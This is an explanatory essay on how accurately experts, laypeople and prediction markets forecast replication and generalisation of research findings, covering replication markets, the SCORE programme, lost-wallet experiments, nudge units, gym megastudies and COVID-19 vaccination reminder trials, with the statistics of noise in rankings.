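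An appendix to the published *Stability of Experimental Results* counts, for each pair of designs, how many of the 105 possible pairs of treatments kept their order. Between key pressing and extra cards, eight pairs reversed with a statistically significant difference in both jobs. Judging by the averages and standard errors, all eight involve the gift. People may have felt that they owed the researchers some extra work in return for the gift, but not seen typing faster as a way to repay it. A firm that relied on the key-pressing result would have dismissed a motivator that works well for getting people to stay longer, and you can't tell from a correlation of 0.65 which treatment caused the reversals.

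### Would richer programmes be less stable?

The ten comparisons come from one task on one website. Every worker read the same instructions on a screen, so staff could not deliver the treatment badly, and local markets, laws or schools could not interfere with it. The men and women, graduates and non-graduates all chose to do small jobs on MTurk, and they probably resemble one another more than the same groups do in the general population. The order of the treatments was also easy to reproduce, because workers scored hundreds of points more under the piece rates at the top than under the appeals at the bottom, with standard errors of about 30. DellaVigna and Pope stress that the lessons are partly specific to this set-up.

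The experts could therefore be right to expect an unstable effect from a programme like mobile banking in Bangladesh. Its effect depends on agents, fees and the jobs available to migrants, each of which has one value per place. In the census study by Dehejia and colleagues, features of the country and year improved predictions more than features of the individual mothers did. The key-pressing data weakly support the same view, because the comparison between countries fell short of the benchmark while the comparisons within the workforce did not. The gift shows that changing what counts as success can reverse a treatment's result, and the definition of success often changes when a programme moves to another country.

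The experts expected some instability but did not predict well where it would occur. Their ten forecast correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, while the actual correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.98. They expected about as much instability across demographic groups, where the results were stable, as on the new task, where they were not, and they failed to anticipate the effect of the measure of output that produced the lowest correlation. Referees who reject a paper because its participants were mostly young or female assume that demographics affect the results. The study tested this assumption more thoroughly than any other, and for the order of treatments it was wrong each time. Finding out whether it is also wrong for schooling or health programmes would take trials in those fields, which usually compare only one or two treatments rather than ranking 15.

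## Forecasts of whether published findings hold in new samples, periods and countries

DellaVigna and Pope asked experts about one task on one website. A larger body of forecasts covers published findings, mostly from psychology and economics, that independent teams later retested with new data. Most of these tests are replications, the easiest case of carrying a finding over to a new sample, because the setting should hardly change and the forecaster mainly judges whether the original finding was sound. When the test takes place in another decade or country, the forecaster must also judge whether a sound finding would hold there.

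### How a replication market works

In a replication market, a type of prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay one token if a replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who puts the chance of success at 70% expects to gain by buying at any price below 0.70 and selling at any price above it. Trading therefore moves the price towards the traders' beliefs, and researchers read the closing price as the group's estimate of the probability of success. Success usually means an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.

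Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the data from four such projects. In each of them a computer program stood ready to buy or sell at any time, and it set the price by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a single replication the formula is

$$\text{price} = \frac{e^{q/b}}{1 + e^{q/b}}$$

where q is the number of contracts that traders have bought on balance and b is a constant that controls how quickly the price moves. The price starts at 0.50. If b is 100, a trader who believes in a 70% chance can buy about 85 contracts before the price reaches 0.70, and they cost her about 51 tokens in total. She gets 85 tokens if the replication succeeds and loses the 51 if it fails, so by her own estimate the purchase is worth 59 on average. A later trader who thinks the chance is only 40% will sell and bring the price down again. People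 who know nothing about a study can leave it alone, whereas a survey average gives everyone's answer equal weight.

The organisers of these markets supply the money that participants trade with. In the most recent market, described in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), each participant received $50 in points, the original articles, the replication plans and short summaries. Participants first gave their own probabilities in a survey, then traded for two weeks.

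Traders bet on the result of a replication, which can be wrong about whether a finding is real. *Replication Markets* (2020) calls a single replication only a proxy for the truth, but one that can be used to update a belief. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being real, and the replication has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect that exists. If the replication succeeds, the chance that the finding is real rises to 97%. If it fails, the chance falls to 9% rather than zero, because the replication would miss one real effect in ten. For the same reason, a contract that pays 1 if the replication succeeds is worth only 0.90 even when everyone knows the finding is real.

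### The record from 2015 to 2026

The four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled were published between 2015 and 2019, and the forecasters in each came mainly from academia. The table also includes the 2026 market, which covered classic studies in social psychology and decision-making. A forecast counts as correct if the closing price, or the average survey answer, was above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that did not.

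| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Economics experiments, 2011–2014 | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| Experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
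| Classic studies, 2026 market | 28 | 57% | 0.70 | 64% | 64% |

Over the first four projects, the markets correctly predicted the outcomes for 75 of 103 findings, or 73%, and the surveys for about 68. Traders were too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Prices below 0.50 were therefore more reliable predictions than higher ones. Only three of the 31 findings that closed below 0.50 replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed. Some of those failures may have been false negatives, because the first two projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the original ones. In the economics project, the market was right about 11 of the 18 findings, no better than predicting that all of them would replicate, since 11 did.

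Prediction markets forecast replication slightly more accurately than surveys, and much of the difference seems to come from the markets' more extreme forecasts. Survey averages cluster near the middle because every uncertain answer pulls them towards 50%. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a vote for or against replication and used the share of votes as the forecast, the average error fell from 0.42 to 0.39, compared with 0.38 for the markets. In the markets, 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour of trading.

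For the classic studies, the correlation between price and outcome was weaker, at 0.43 against 0.58 in the pooled data, and it was close to zero in the first of the two trading rounds. The market's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.22, hardly better than the 0.245 from giving every study the true average of 57%. Chandrashekar and colleagues treat these figures as suggestive because they cover only 28 findings, and they conclude that forecasts can complement replications but not replace them. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) used market prices to help choose which of 41 online experiments to repeat. The survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes of the 26 they repeated.

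The largest effort is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 of those papers. By the usual criterion, 49% of the papers replicated, although 13 definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A forecaster who expected the replications to match the published effect sizes would therefore have been far off on many findings that did replicate.

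Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 SCORE papers. One ran surveys and prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, had small groups judge each paper, discuss it and judge it again, and then combined their answers mathematically. *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of the data, lists 38 ways of combining them. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked both sets of forecasts against replications. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that did not, and guessing gives 0.5. The market team classified 73% of the findings correctly and repliCATS 68%.

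The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated the replications, gives success rates of 76% and 78% in its press release *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), but those come from each team's best-performing metric. The check used only 37 replications, so a hit rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The forecasts for the thousands of other papers remain untested. Three automated systems that SCORE commissioned did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems could not separate replicable claims from the rest.

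### What the forecasters seem to go by

Much of what forecasters know is in the original paper. Gordon and colleagues split the 103 findings at an original p-value of 0.005, a stricter threshold for significance that some statisticians have proposed. Of the findings at or below it, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that 46 findings were at or below the threshold and 57 were above it. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been correct for 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. The markets were still better at finer distinctions, because their prices correlated more closely with the outcomes than this two-way split did.

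A project on COVID-19 preprints had a similar result. Its organisers set each market's opening price from the original p-value. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the opening prices classified 76% of the findings correctly and the closing prices 69%. The difference is too small to show that trading reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that trading improved it.

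People without specialist training can also use a claim's plausibility to predict whether it will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology judged 27 prominent findings. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Groups of novices also took part in the COVID-19 project. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* that assessing some findings may not require expertise. If so, forecasting replications well does not show that someone has deep knowledge of the people or places involved.

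### Sound findings and suitable settings

No replication is exact, so calling a new study a replication means assuming that its differences from the original are unimportant. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which feature of Obama they think mattered.

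A small formula separates the two judgments a forecaster makes. Let π be the probability that the original finding is real, h the probability that a real finding also holds in the new setting, and w the power of the new test. If there is no effect in the new setting, chance still produces a significant result in the expected direction 2.5% of the time. The probability of success is then

$$S = \pi h w + 0.025\,(1 - \pi h)$$

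In a close replication, h (the chance that a real finding holds in the new setting) is near 1, so a forecaster only needs to estimate π (the chance that the finding is real). With power of 0.9, a solid finding with π = 0.9 has an 81% chance of replicating, and a doubtful one with π = 0.3 has a 29% chance. In a country where any real finding has an 80% chance of holding, these chances fall to 66% and 24%, but the order is the same. A forecaster who knew nothing about the country could still rank the findings correctly and would appear to be a good judge of context.

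If both findings are solid, with π = 0.9, but one has a 90% chance of holding in the new country and the other only 40%, their chances of success are 73% and 34%. The original p-values and sample sizes don't reflect this difference, and someone who is good only at spotting false positives would give both the same forecast. Skill at predicting replications helps in estimating π, but a ministry that already trusts a trial and wants to know whether the programme suits its own schools needs an estimate of h.

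Prediction markets did badly in a study where traders had no earlier run of the same experiment to assess. Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, set up markets on 22 hypotheses from another DARPA programme, in which researchers tested established theories with new experimental designs. The 39 active traders bet on whether the data would support each hypothesis and on the size of the effect. Neither the markets nor a survey predicted the outcomes well. The sample is small, and the study covers new designs rather than new places.

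Replication projects also tend to leave out the questions that would test how well forecasters judge the effects of context. Many Labs 2 repeated 28 findings, but its prediction market covered only 24 because the other four concerned differences between cultures.

### Twenty-nine findings about Japanese firms

The most direct test of forecasts about other times comes from the study of corporate strategy. Delios, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the generalizability of research findings from archival data*, used a large dataset on the foreign investments of Japanese firms, which Delios had first assembled. Many researchers had published papers using only certain years or countries from it, so the team could repeat an analysis on data the original paper had left out or on years added since. From 112 papers, the team chose 29 that needed no major new data collection, and they did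 so before running any analysis.

One original paper found that subsidiaries in Shanghai, China's commercial centre, survived longer than those in Beijing, its political centre. The replication team tested the same idea in Vietnam, comparing Ho Chi Minh City with Hanoi. Another paper found that Japanese firms were less likely to build plants in countries with higher tax rates, and the team repeated the analysis for the decades before and after the original study period. Unlike the experiments in the previous section, these studies rely on statistical associations in existing records, because researchers cannot randomly assign companies to cities.

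Two analysts worked independently on each paper and then compared their results. They first attempted a reproduction, running the same analysis on the same data, and consulted the original researchers about the method. They then applied the same analysis to new data in 52 tests, 42 of them in other periods and 10 in other countries.

| Test | Tests run | Supported the original result | When the finding had reproduced | When it had not |
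|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 29 | 45% | – | – |
| Other years | 42 | 55% | 84% (16 of 19) | 30% (7 of 23) |
| Other countries | 10 | 40% | 57% (4 of 7) | 0% (0 of 3) |

Support was more common in other years than in the original data. The two rates are not directly comparable, because each paper had one reproduction but could have several tests in new periods. The analysts also had to rebuild each analysis from the published description without the original code, so a missing detail could make a reproduction fail even when the pattern was real.

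Ten of the 29 findings both reproduced and generalised, 13 did neither, three reproduced without generalising, and three generalised without reproducing. Predicting that the findings that reproduced would generalise and the others would not would therefore have been correct for 23 of the 29, without any knowledge of Japan, Vietnam or the 1990s. This is surprising in a field founded on the idea that strategies depend on local conditions. The new tests had an average power of only about 0.66, so about a third of them would have failed even if every finding were real and held everywhere. Delios and colleagues conclude that 84% is about as high as the rate could realistically have been.

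Their evidence that context matters little is less complete than these rates suggest. Twenty findings had more than one new test, and for half of those the effect size varied between tests by more than sampling error would explain, sometimes by a lot. All 29 findings concern investments by Japanese firms, and only ten tests were in a new country. A finding that holds for Japanese firms in both the 1990s and the 2000s may still fail for Brazilian firms.

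Before the results were out, 238 scientists recruited through social media read the papers and forecast the probability that each original result would appear again in the same data, and the probability that it would appear in a different period. On average they put the chance of holding in another period at 57%, and 55% of the tests they forecast were successful. They also gave higher probabilities to the findings that held. They were much too optimistic about reproduction in the same data, forecasting 71% when the actual rate was 45%, and their forecasts were only weakly related to which findings reproduced. That relationship disappeared in some alternative analyses.

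Delios and colleagues suggest that reproduction depends on things a reader cannot see, such as how carefully the original researchers recorded their code, while generalisation depends on whether the theory is right. The forecasters seem to have known something about the findings. It is harder to tell whether they also knew something about the periods, because a generally plausible claim will tend to hold in any decade, and a forecaster could do well by judging plausibility alone.

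The survey did not cover the tests in other countries because there were too few of them. It also did not ask for effect sizes, since many of the original results were complex, such as an inverted U-shaped relationship between the number of expatriate managers and a joint venture's performance. So the abstract's claim that scientists could anticipate which effects would find support in new samples applies to the sign and significance of effects in other years. The survey does not show whether the same scientists could have predicted which findings from China would also hold in Vietnam.

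### Replications across cultures

Including several cultures from the start allows a stricter test of competing ideas about context. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *A creative destruction approach to replication*, did this for Implicit Puritanism, the theory that Americans have unconscious moral intuitions about work and sex inherited from the country's Protestant founders. They also drew predictions from competing theories and added new populations and measures to distinguish between them, whereas an ordinary replication would compare Implicit Puritanism only with the possibility of no effect. If Implicit Puritanism is right, the effects should appear among Americans and be weaker or absent elsewhere. If people in general attach moral value to work, the effects should appear in every population. If the original results were false positives, the effects should not appear in any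 population.

Several of the findings appeared in the comparison cultures as well as in the United States, and others failed in every sample. Overall, the evidence indicated that people across cultures attach moral value to work. A forecaster who accepted the original theory would have wrongly predicted a cultural difference, much as the experts in the button-pressing study wrongly expected men and women to respond to different motivators.

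Tierney's team also had outside researchers forecast the direction and size of the effects. This tests judgment about context better than asking only whether an effect will be significant. If an effect is 0.4 SD in one country and 0.1 SD in another, both are significant with large samples, so a forecaster who expected 0.4 SD in both would answer the yes-or-no question correctly twice despite missing a fourfold difference. *Creative destruction in science* describes two more projects of the same type, on working parents' reasoning about day care and on gender discrimination in hiring.

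### Officials who must apply evidence elsewhere

Policymakers have to decide what a trial in one country means for their own. The economist Eva Vivalt and her coauthors studied how they do this by running experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Compared with researchers, policymakers cared more about where a study took place and other features that affect whether its results apply elsewhere, and less about how well it identified cause and effect. Policymakers would accept a programme that raised school enrolment by about 6 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it, which is a large difference because most programmes raise enrolment by less than that in total.

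Whether a preference for local evidence is sensible depends on how much effects vary between places. Suppose that five foreign trials each have a standard error of 2 points, and that a small local trial has a standard error of 4. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across countries. As a guide to the effect at home, the average of k foreign trials with standard error σ has a squared error of

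$$V = \tau^2 + \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{k}$$

The first term reflects how much the home country may differ from the average one, and it remains however many foreign trials there are. The best weight for the local trial is V/(V + 16), where 16 is the square of its standard error. If effects hardly vary between countries, with τ = 1, then V is 2 and the best weight is 11%. It rises to 42% with τ = 3 and 73% with τ = 6. An official who relies mainly on the local trial is therefore assuming that effects differ a great deal between countries. Effects often did not differ that much among the Japanese firms, but they may for a reform that depends on teachers and local government.

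Another experiment drew on Metaketa, a set of coordinated field trials in several countries that tested whether giving voters information about politicians changes how they vote. On average, the information made no difference. Policymakers saw results from some sites and then updated their beliefs about the others, which is the task the formula describes. Someone who expected a large effect in a remaining country should move their forecast most of the way towards zero if the results seen so far are similar, and less far if they vary widely.

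Officials seem to find this adjustment difficult. When Vivalt and Aidan Coville of the World Bank showed policymakers new results, the policymakers changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. An official who ignores precision will give a local trial of 200 people the same weight as one of 20,000. In the example above, if the local trial's standard error were 1 point instead of 4, its proper weight at τ = 3 would rise from 42% to 92%.

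## Forecasts of large field trials

Policymakers usually want to know what people will do in ordinary life, such as whether they will get vaccinated, go to the gym or hand in a lost wallet. Researchers have collected forecasts for several large trials of such behaviour. Forecasters got the direction of an effect wrong in some trials, and its size or the ranking of the treatments wrong in others.

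### Lost wallets in 40 countries

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues sent assistants into banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations in 355 cities. Each assistant gave an employee at the counter a transparent card case, said they had found it around the corner, and left in a hurry. The case held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held money, worth $13.45 adjusted for local prices. The team handed in 17,303 of these "wallets" and counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

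Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country had a statistically significant fall. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also handed in wallets containing $94.15, and employees reported those most often.

Cohn and colleagues then asked 299 non-experts and 279 leading academic economists to forecast the reporting rates for the United States. The most accurate non-experts could win a cash bonus.

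| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts' average forecast (United States) | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' average forecast (United States) | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Result (United States, United Kingdom and Poland) | 46% | 61% | 72% |

The economists came closer than the non-experts, but 49% of them expected the rate to fall as the money increased and only 29% expected it to rise. In both groups, the forecast changes differed significantly from the actual changes in the United States. The forecasters got the direction wrong, and averaging more economists' forecasts would not have corrected this, because the mistaken view was the most common one.

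Most theories also predicted the wrong direction. In standard economic models, people keep more wallets as the gain from keeping them grows, even if they care somewhat about the owner. When asked for their reasons, the non-experts expected self-interest to grow with the amount and gave little weight to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. Cohn and colleagues favour this dislike as the explanation for the result. In surveys in the same three countries, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Fear of being caught does not explain the result well, since security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference. Employees were not keeping the cash either, since more than 98% of the money in an audited subset of wallets came back.

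The economists were forecasting the effect of a new treatment in a familiar country. The share of wallets that employees reported ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, but adding money raised it by about 11 points in countries with low and high rates alike. A forecaster who had seen the results from a few countries could therefore have predicted the gain in the others with little error. The study shows that experts misjudged the treatment's effect, but it did not test how well they could predict that effect in one country from results in another.

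### How much nudges achieve in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that forbids nothing and hardly changes the financial incentives. More than 200 government teams around the world, often called nudge units, design and test nudges. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collects every trial that two of these teams had run in the United States since 2015. One, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, works with federal agencies, and the other, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, worked mainly with cities. The main sample has 126 trials of 243 nudges, involving over 23 million people. A typical trial tested a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan.

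In the nudge units' trials, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In 26 trials from academic journals, which tested 74 nudges, the average effect was 8.7 points. This gap made the nudge units' trials a good test for forecasters, because the evidence most of them knew came from the journals.

DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to forecast the average effect of nudges in trials published in academic journals and in trials run by nudge units. For the journal trials, the median forecast was 6 percentage points and the mean was 8, not far from the published figure. For the nudge units, the median was 4 points, almost three times the actual effect, and the mean was 5.8. People who worked on nudges themselves were much closer, with a median forecast of 1.95 points. Almost everyone who forecast too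 large an effect still got its sign right.

Overestimating effects leads to trials that are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the median forecast, a 4-point rise from a base of 17.2%, a researcher needs about 1,400 people in each group. Detecting the 1.4-point rise that nudge units typically achieve takes about 11,400. A researcher who planned for the median forecast would therefore recruit about an eighth of the people required, and would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the typical effect.

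Forecasters may have overestimated because they did not adjust the published effects for selective publication. The typical group in the journal trials had 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 6 points, and researchers rarely wrote up or published trials without a significant result. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that such a trial was about one tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. After they corrected for this, the average effect in the journals fell to 3.2 points, although the standard error was 1.9.

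The nudges also differed. Academics more often used face-to-face contact or redesigned the choice, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails. *RCTs to scale*, in the version *Econometrica* published in 2022, attributes about 70% of the gap between the journals and the nudge units to selective publication, and most of the rest to the different kinds of nudge. On those figures, about five points of the seven-point gap arose because selective publication inflated the journal results, and roughly two reflect what an agency can deliver. Forecasters need to allow for both, and those who consider only how government differs from a university would miss the larger one.

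### Fifty-four programmes for gym members

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time on one population with one outcome. Ordinary trials differ in their participants and measures, which makes their results hard to rank. A megastudy removes those differences, so it is well suited to testing whether forecasters can rank treatments correctly.

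Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published a large field trial on exercise in *Nature* in 2021. Thirty scientists from 15 universities worked in small teams to design 54 four-week digital programmes, using text messages, emails and rewards, for 61,293 members of an American gym chain. According to *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* on the science news site Scimex, 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Chance alone would produce only one or two such results among 54 programmes, so most of these gains must be real.

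The team asked 547 outside observers, 301 of them laypeople and the rest professionals, to forecast how many visits each programme would add. Inverse's online article *Habit Forming* reports that they expected a programme in which people listed obstacles to exercise and planned around them to do well, but it was among the worst. A free audiobook that members could listen to only at the gym was among the best, though the observers had doubted it. The forecasts ranked the programmes poorly, and ranking matters most to a gym chain choosing one programme out of 54.

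A ranking of 54 programmes by even a fairly skilled group will contain some large mistakes, so two examples do not prove that the whole ranking was worthless. The trial's results are also noisy. If 9% was about the smallest effect that reached significance, the standard error was around 4.6% for each programme's effect and between 4.6% and 6.5% for a comparison between two programmes, depending on the size of the control group. That is precise enough to distinguish the best programme from one with no effect, but not to reliably distinguish a programme that raised visits by 9% from one that raised them by 14%. The obstacle-listing programme and the audiobook came near opposite ends of the results, so noise is a poor explanation for the forecasters' error about them.

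### Political messages

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how well forecasters could predict the persuasive effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The forecasters were professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and a sample of the public. The effects were measured in survey experiments, in which people read a message and then gave their opinion, so they are effects on stated opinions, not votes.

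Political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade people, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). *No-one is good at judging spin*, a Cosmos magazine article on the study, reports that neither group did much better than chance. Both groups again failed to rank the messages accurately by effect.

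The comparison with the public is hard to interpret because it depends on how much the messages on an issue differed in persuasiveness. If they differed widely, professionals doing no better than laypeople would count strongly against their expertise. If they barely differed, nobody could have predicted well, and the two groups would have tied regardless of what they knew.

### Aid, local knowledge and a pilot that found nothing

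Local knowledge may help a forecaster more than academic training does. A study by the economist Katherine Casey and her coauthors allows a comparison of the two. They revisited a programme in Sierra Leone 11 years after it began giving randomly chosen villages money for projects that the villagers chose and managed themselves. The programme had produced large and lasting gains in local public facilities and market activity, and modest improvements in local institutions.

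Casey's team had collected forecasts from policymakers and academics in Sierra Leone and abroad. The local policymakers were too optimistic about the programme, while the foreign academics were too pessimistic. Neither the policymakers' knowledge of the country nor the academics' familiarity with research on such programmes made their forecasts accurate. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have cancelled part of the error. This would not have worked for the lost-wallet forecasts, because economists and the public erred in the same direction.

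Forecasters can also ignore evidence they are shown. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), Mats Ahrenshop, Miriam Golden and colleagues asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast a field trial's effects and its compliance rate, the share of people assigned to the treatment who take it up. The average effect on everyone assigned is roughly the compliance rate times the effect on those who take the treatment up. If 40% of people answer a phone call that raises their score by 5 points, the group's average rises by 2 points.

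The team randomly assigned two primes in the survey to see whether they would shift people's forecasts. One put the question about compliance first, which could have reminded forecasters that many people assigned to the treatment would never receive it. The other told forecasters that an earlier pilot had found no effect. Neither prime made a difference, and the forecasts were far too optimistic. Self-described experts in the subject were particularly reluctant to take account of the pilot.

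The pilot's result should have affected forecasts, by an amount that depends on the pilot's size. A small pilot can miss a real effect, so a forecaster might reasonably have lowered her estimate only a little. Leaving it unchanged would be justified only if the pilot were too imprecise to be informative or she already knew about it. The academics in the button-pressing study reacted similarly when they learned how noisy the card-typing job was.

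### From online answers to actual vaccinations

Many teams choose an intervention by testing it online, where people read a message and say what they would do. The online test then serves as a kind of forecast, and it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to an expert's judgment. COVID-19 vaccination reminders are a good case for studying this because the same researchers tested the same messages online and in the field.

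Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, worked with UCLA Health, a hospital and clinic system in Los Angeles, to randomly assign 93,354 eligible patients to receive a text reminder or no reminder. Most of the patients were over 65. Without a reminder, 13.9% got a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks. A reminder raised this by 3.6 percentage points. Half of the reminders also used "ownership" wording, which said that a vaccine had just become available to the patient and included the phrase "claim your dose". This wording added another 1.1 points. In a separate random split, half of the reminders included a link to a two-minute video that corrected common misconceptions, but the team found no evidence that the video helped.

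The team also showed the reminders to 3,181 people online and asked how likely they were to get vaccinated. The video slightly increased stated intentions, and the ownership wording did not. In the field, only the ownership wording had worked.

Low viewership probably explains part of the video's failure. The online participants had to watch it, but fewer than 21% of the patients chose to. An effect of 2 points among those who watched would have shrunk to about 0.4 points across everyone who received the link. That is only about one and a half times the standard error of that comparison, so the field trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on viewers. This hardly matters to a health system, which can send a link but cannot make patients watch. Dai and colleagues also suggest that online participants did not anticipate the motivating effect of the ownership wording. The online and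 field samples differed in age and other ways, so the team could not determine which explanation was right.

Some planners correct for the gap between intentions and behaviour with a fixed conversion rate. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* assumes a rate of 0.6, or six vaccinations for every ten people who change their stated view, while estimates from other research range from 0.33 to 0.55. Like shrinkage, a fixed rate does not change the ranking of the effects. No single rate would have worked in the UCLA trial, because one feature had an effect only online and the other only in the field.

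#### Three sources of evidence for a booster campaign

A later study by many of the same researchers, *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024), compared different kinds of evidence in one setting. It included three simultaneous trials with UCLA Health patients due for a COVID-19 booster. The analysis covers 314,824 patients, who received either no message or one of 14. Without a message, 12.4% got a booster within four weeks. Messages raised that by 1.1 percentage points on average.

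The first trial used messages that had worked in earlier field experiments. The ownership wording with a link to one particular pharmacy raised uptake by 1.9 points, the largest effect of the 14. Across the three trials, messages with the ownership wording beat those without it by 0.8 points, close to the 1.1 points of the year before. The similar result is reassuring because patients had been hearing about COVID-19 vaccines for nearly two years, but it is not conclusive because the comparison across trials was exploratory. In the comparison the team had planned in advance, adding the ownership wording and a link to a doctor's recommendation raised uptake by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

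For the second trial, the team wrote messages to address misconceptions about the booster or to praise patients for completing their first vaccinations. Among 1,774 people online, these messages scored higher than a simple reminder on persuasiveness and raised intentions by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale. Among 111,126 patients, they did between 0.1 points worse and 0.3 points better than the simple reminder, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

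Two of the three messages in the third trial encouraged patients to get a flu jab at the same appointment, which should save time and trouble. The idea appealed to experts. The team asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences and 498 members of the public which message would work best.

| Choice of best message | Experts (40) | Public (498) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the two flu-jab messages | 85% | 93% | 67% |
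| The message that presented both vaccines together | 60% | 70% | 33% |

The message that presented both vaccines together was the only one of the 14 that did not significantly beat sending nothing, with an estimated gain of 0.3 points. Together, the two flu-jab messages did 0.25 points worse than the simple reminder, though the confidence interval ran from 0.8 points worse to 0.3 points better. The public had shown the same preference as the experts, but more strongly.

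In this trial, people's stated intentions predicted behavior better than their opinions of the messages did. Online readers rated the flu-jab messages as more convenient and more persuasive, but they were hardly more likely to say that they would get a booster, and patients sent those messages in the field were no more likely to get one. But intentions had been misleading in the second trial, so a planner could not have known in advance which online measure to trust. Earlier field results from the same patients were the most dependable source, but they are also the most expensive to obtain.

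### Ranking arms that barely differ

In the forecasters' defense, some of these tasks may have been impossible. If two treatments in a trial have nearly the same true effect, their order in the results depends mostly on which patients happened to be assigned to each, and nobody can forecast that.

How much of the ranking is luck can be worked out. Let δ be the true difference between two messages and s the standard error of the difference that the trial measures. The probability that the trial puts them in the true order is

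$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a normally distributed error falls below a given value. P is also the highest success rate that a forecaster who knew the true effects could achieve for that pair. In the booster trials, each message went to about 18,500 of the patients in the analysis and about 13% of them got a booster. The standard error is then

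$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.13 \times 0.87}{18{,}500}} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

| True difference between two messages | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 61% |
| 0.2 points | 72% |
| 0.4 points | 87% |
| 0.8 points | 99% |

A forecaster who knew that one message was truly 0.1 points better than another would still appear wrong almost four times in ten. To detect a true difference of 0.2 points with 80% power, the researchers would have needed about 440,000 patients per message, more than the 386,615 they assigned across all three trials. The ownership wording's 0.8-point effect was easily large enough to detect.

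A similar limit applies when many messages are ranked at once. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of τ, and each estimate has a standard error of σ, then the correlation between a perfect forecast and the results is, on average,

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If the standard deviation of the true effects (τ) is twice that of the noise (σ), a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects. If τ is half of σ, the correlation would be only 0.45, and an expert with some skill could easily look like a guesser. Researchers can estimate τ from the results, because the variance of the measured effects is the variance of the true effects plus that of the noise. Comparing forecasters' correlations with this maximum (r_max) instead of with 1 would show how much of a poor ranking is due to the forecasters rather than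 the noise.

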